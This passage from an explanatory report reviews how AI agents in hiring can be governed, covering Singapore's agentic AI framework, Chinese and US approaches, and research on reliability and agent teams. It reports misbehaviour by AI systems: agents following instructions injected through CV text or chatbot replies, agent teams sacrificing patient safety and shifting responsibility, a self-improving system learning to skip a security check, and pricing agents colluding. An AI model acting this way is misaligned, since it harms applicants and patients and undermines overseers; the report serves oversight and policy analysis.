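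Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so an overseer cannot check such a task by redoing it, but she has good reason to check because a model fails half of the tasks at its horizon. The figure also does not apply directly to office work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are self-contained and well specified, and the times are for someone with little prior context, such as a new hire. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Choosing whom to interview also depends on judgement, because there is no set of correct answers to check against.

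Agents are less robust on long tasks because mistakes accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent per step, the agent would complete 50 steps without a mistake 61 percent of the time, and 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. Agents do repair some of their mistakes, so the formula is pessimistic, but it shows why good results on single steps are a poor guide to performance on the whole task. Attacks on agents can also do more harm. Hidden text in a CV could raise its score in the old ranking tool, but it might get an agent to email other people's CVs to a stranger.

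Unfairness is harder to find. The agent might search longer for references from employers it recognises and so gather less evidence about applicants who worked abroad. Someone who compared only the final scores would see a gap but couldn't tell which step caused it.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, presents it as the first comprehensive guide for companies deploying agents. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 in May after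 feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations assess risk before they build an agent. They should consider how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and how freely the agent chooses its steps, then give the agent only the tools and data that the task needs. IMDA prefers hard limits to instructions, because an agent can ignore or lose track of an instruction in its prompt. If the hiring agent doesn't need the salary database, for example, the employer should block its access. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

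In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation firm Dayos sorted tasks this way, scoring each type of IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Resolve the request with the user; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
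| 10% | Security changes | Nothing |

IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. It recommends approval points for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, and users can add their own. Each approval request should be short and make the risk clear. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default. A rejection email from the hiring agent would need approval both because it concerns someone's livelihood and because the employer cannot unsend it.

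The framework gives stronger guidance than the 2020 assessment list on checking whether oversight works. IMDA advises organisations to audit their overseers by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very short reviews may mean that the overseers approve everything. However, a recruiter who rarely overrides a very good agent may be doing her job well, and only a test that includes known mistakes would show whether she is.

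Accountability is divided among the senior managers who decide what agents may be used for, the teams that build and secure them, and the staff who use them. If a vendor supplies the agent, the contract should specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. If the vendor reveals too little about it, the employer should either restrict what the agent can access or look for an alternative.

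Before launch, organisations should test the entire workflow, repeat the tests, and test agents both individually and together. They should then release the agent gradually and keep monitoring it. A trial by Google and Singapore's government shows why tests should cover an agent's intermediate steps. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it entered personal details that the application did not need. The testers had logged its reasoning, which showed that it sometimes treated all the information it had as required.

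Fairness gets much less attention. IMDA lists biased actions, including hiring decisions, among five kinds of harm, and says that existing fairness principles still apply. But its example tests cover task completion, policy compliance, correct tool use and robustness, with no comparison between groups. The recruitment company X0PA, another case study, keeps human approval for shortlisting and final selection. It also trains recruiters to expect that its agents may misread non-standard career paths and be less sure about candidates with little recorded history, who include the migrants and carers discussed earlier. This training is useful, but recruiters would be better equipped if they also knew how often the agents misjudged such candidates.

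IMDA warns that companies' pricing agents could settle on higher prices without being told to collude. It also warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work, and recommends training so that people can still do critical tasks by hand. It presents lost skills mainly as a risk to the company's ability to keep operating. This gives employers a self-interested reason to act, which the 2019 European guidelines did not offer.

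### The Chinese framework and the US initiative

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* appeared in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It is non-binding and covers AI in general, not only agents. The revision added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and it grades risk by a system's setting, capability and scale of use. It covers a broader range of societal risks than Singapore's text, including risks to employment and from emotional dependence on humanlike systems.

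In the United States, NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative is a programme for producing standards and does not itself set requirements for companies. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Elsewhere in NIST's work, the *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* puts testing and evaluation first among five areas, none of which is specifically about fairness.

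| | Singapore | China | NIST initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Approval points for risky actions, with audits of overseers | People keep ultimate control | No set approval points |
| Technical limits | Minimum access, hard limits, an identity for each agent | Safeguards that depend on the level of risk | Agent identity, permissions and security |
| Testing | Whole workflows, repeated, before and after launch | Safety testing as part of risk management | Security research, alongside NIST's general work on testing |
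| Fairness | A named risk, with no test by group | A named risk | No strand of its own |
| Society | Lost skills, collusion between agents | Employment, dependence, social order | No strand of its own |

Singapore's text is the only one of the three that an employer could follow step by step. China's text says people must stay in control but doesn't specify which of the 5,000 actions someone should approve. NIST's approach may matter more in the long run, because an approval point depends on the system that identifies the agent and blocks it while it waits. The privacy regulators of France, Britain and Spain have also published on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

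### Consistency on easy questions

A system that acts thousands of times needs to be right every time, and most benchmarks do not measure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86 percent on this measure.

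On one try, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2 percent, but on the stricter measure they scored 92.4 and 63.0 percent. An employer comparing the two agents only by their single-try scores could easily think the choice hardly mattered.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random over all its answers, it would have got sixteen right in a row only about 70 percent of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the lost reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and one test of each question is enough to reveal these. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and finding those takes repeated tests.

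Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. This is a problem for IMDA's suggestion that agents monitor other agents, because a second model may miss what the first missed.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so models are probably more reliable in everyday use. They also tested single answers, with no tools and no chance to notice a mistake later. Individual human testers were right 91 percent of the time on the original version of each question, so sending every doubtful case to a human would not remove all the mistakes.

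### Teams of agents and the safety lead

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine (a project manager and eight programmers), all running on the same model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

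No one could both stay within the budget and treat every patient with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget allowed treatment for at most 14 people, so staying within it meant missing at least half of the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So neither tests of a single agent nor a team's results on a different task predicted how a team of the same agents would behave.

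On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to treat the problem as someone else's. Reviews by other agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

What helped was to make one programmer agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any part of it.

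| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points |
| Team with both | 32 points |

The lead alone worked better on some models than on others, and the combination was more reliable. Even the combination closed only part of the gap for one model on the recommender. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently. The measure also rewards caution without limit, so software that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score.

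The finding supports IMDA's advice to test agents together, but it is hard to reconcile with the advice to give each agent as little access as possible, because a safety lead needs access to everything. An employer could let the lead read and stop everything while a person approves its changes, though nobody in this study tried that arrangement. It can also be hard to find out why a team of agents failed. HIVEMIND's *Trustworthy AI is becoming harder to define* (2026), from an EU-funded project, reports that eight multi-agent systems for writing software had almost no means of diagnosing their own failures.

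### Testing agents without harming outsiders

Testing an agent with working tools risks affecting people who have nothing to do with the test. IMDA advises organisations to weigh the need for realism in testing against the danger of prematurely giving an agent tools that affect the outside world.

The trial by Google and Singapore's government also included an agent that tests the safety of chatbots. It worked with real chatbots, some of them in a staging environment, a copy separated from the public service. The testers also set up a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions, as an attacker could. In some instances the agent followed the instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses.

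Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites, one of the remedies IMDA mentions, would block such addresses even if the agent misjudged them and nobody was watching. Similarly, the employer could test its hiring agent on an email system that doesn't deliver messages, so that a mistake would not send rejections to real people.

### Approving actions or limiting them in advance

The best argument for having a person approve each important action is that earlier tests can miss important problems. A team of agents can behave worse than a single agent did in its test, and a model that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Agents also change after testing. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a self-improving system learned from a tampered benchmark to skip a standard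 security check. Its successors still skipped the check after further training on a clean benchmark. Someone who has to approve each release at least has a chance to notice such a change. Human approval also means that a rejected applicant can ask the person who made the decision about it.

Human approval works badly when people receive too many requests. The experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect a recruiter to judge her four-hundredth request of the day carefully. Reviewers may also miss a harmful plan if each step looks harmless on its own. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's case studies, requests permission before running a command but can save the answer permanently for that project. This greatly reduces interruptions, but most later commands of that kind then run without a new decision. The software prompts the programmer again if a command looks suspicious.

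Unlike human approvers, hard limits do not become less reliable through fatigue. An agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment, whatever it has read in a CV. Moving effort from approvals to limits and testing also follows the European rule that weaker oversight calls for more testing. This shift seems clearly right for most of the hiring agent's 5,000 actions, such as opening a file or looking up an employer, because human approval would add almost nothing.

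Access controls cannot prevent unfair rejections, because they only stop an agent from doing things it has no permission to do, and an agent that unfairly rejects carers has permission to reject applicants. The employer could hold all the rejections for two days instead of sending them one by one, so that they could still be reversed. During that time, the recruiter could compare the results for familiar and unfamiliar CVs and read the hundred unfamiliar ones herself before releasing the batch. She would then make one important decision using that evidence instead of approving nearly a thousand emails individually without it.
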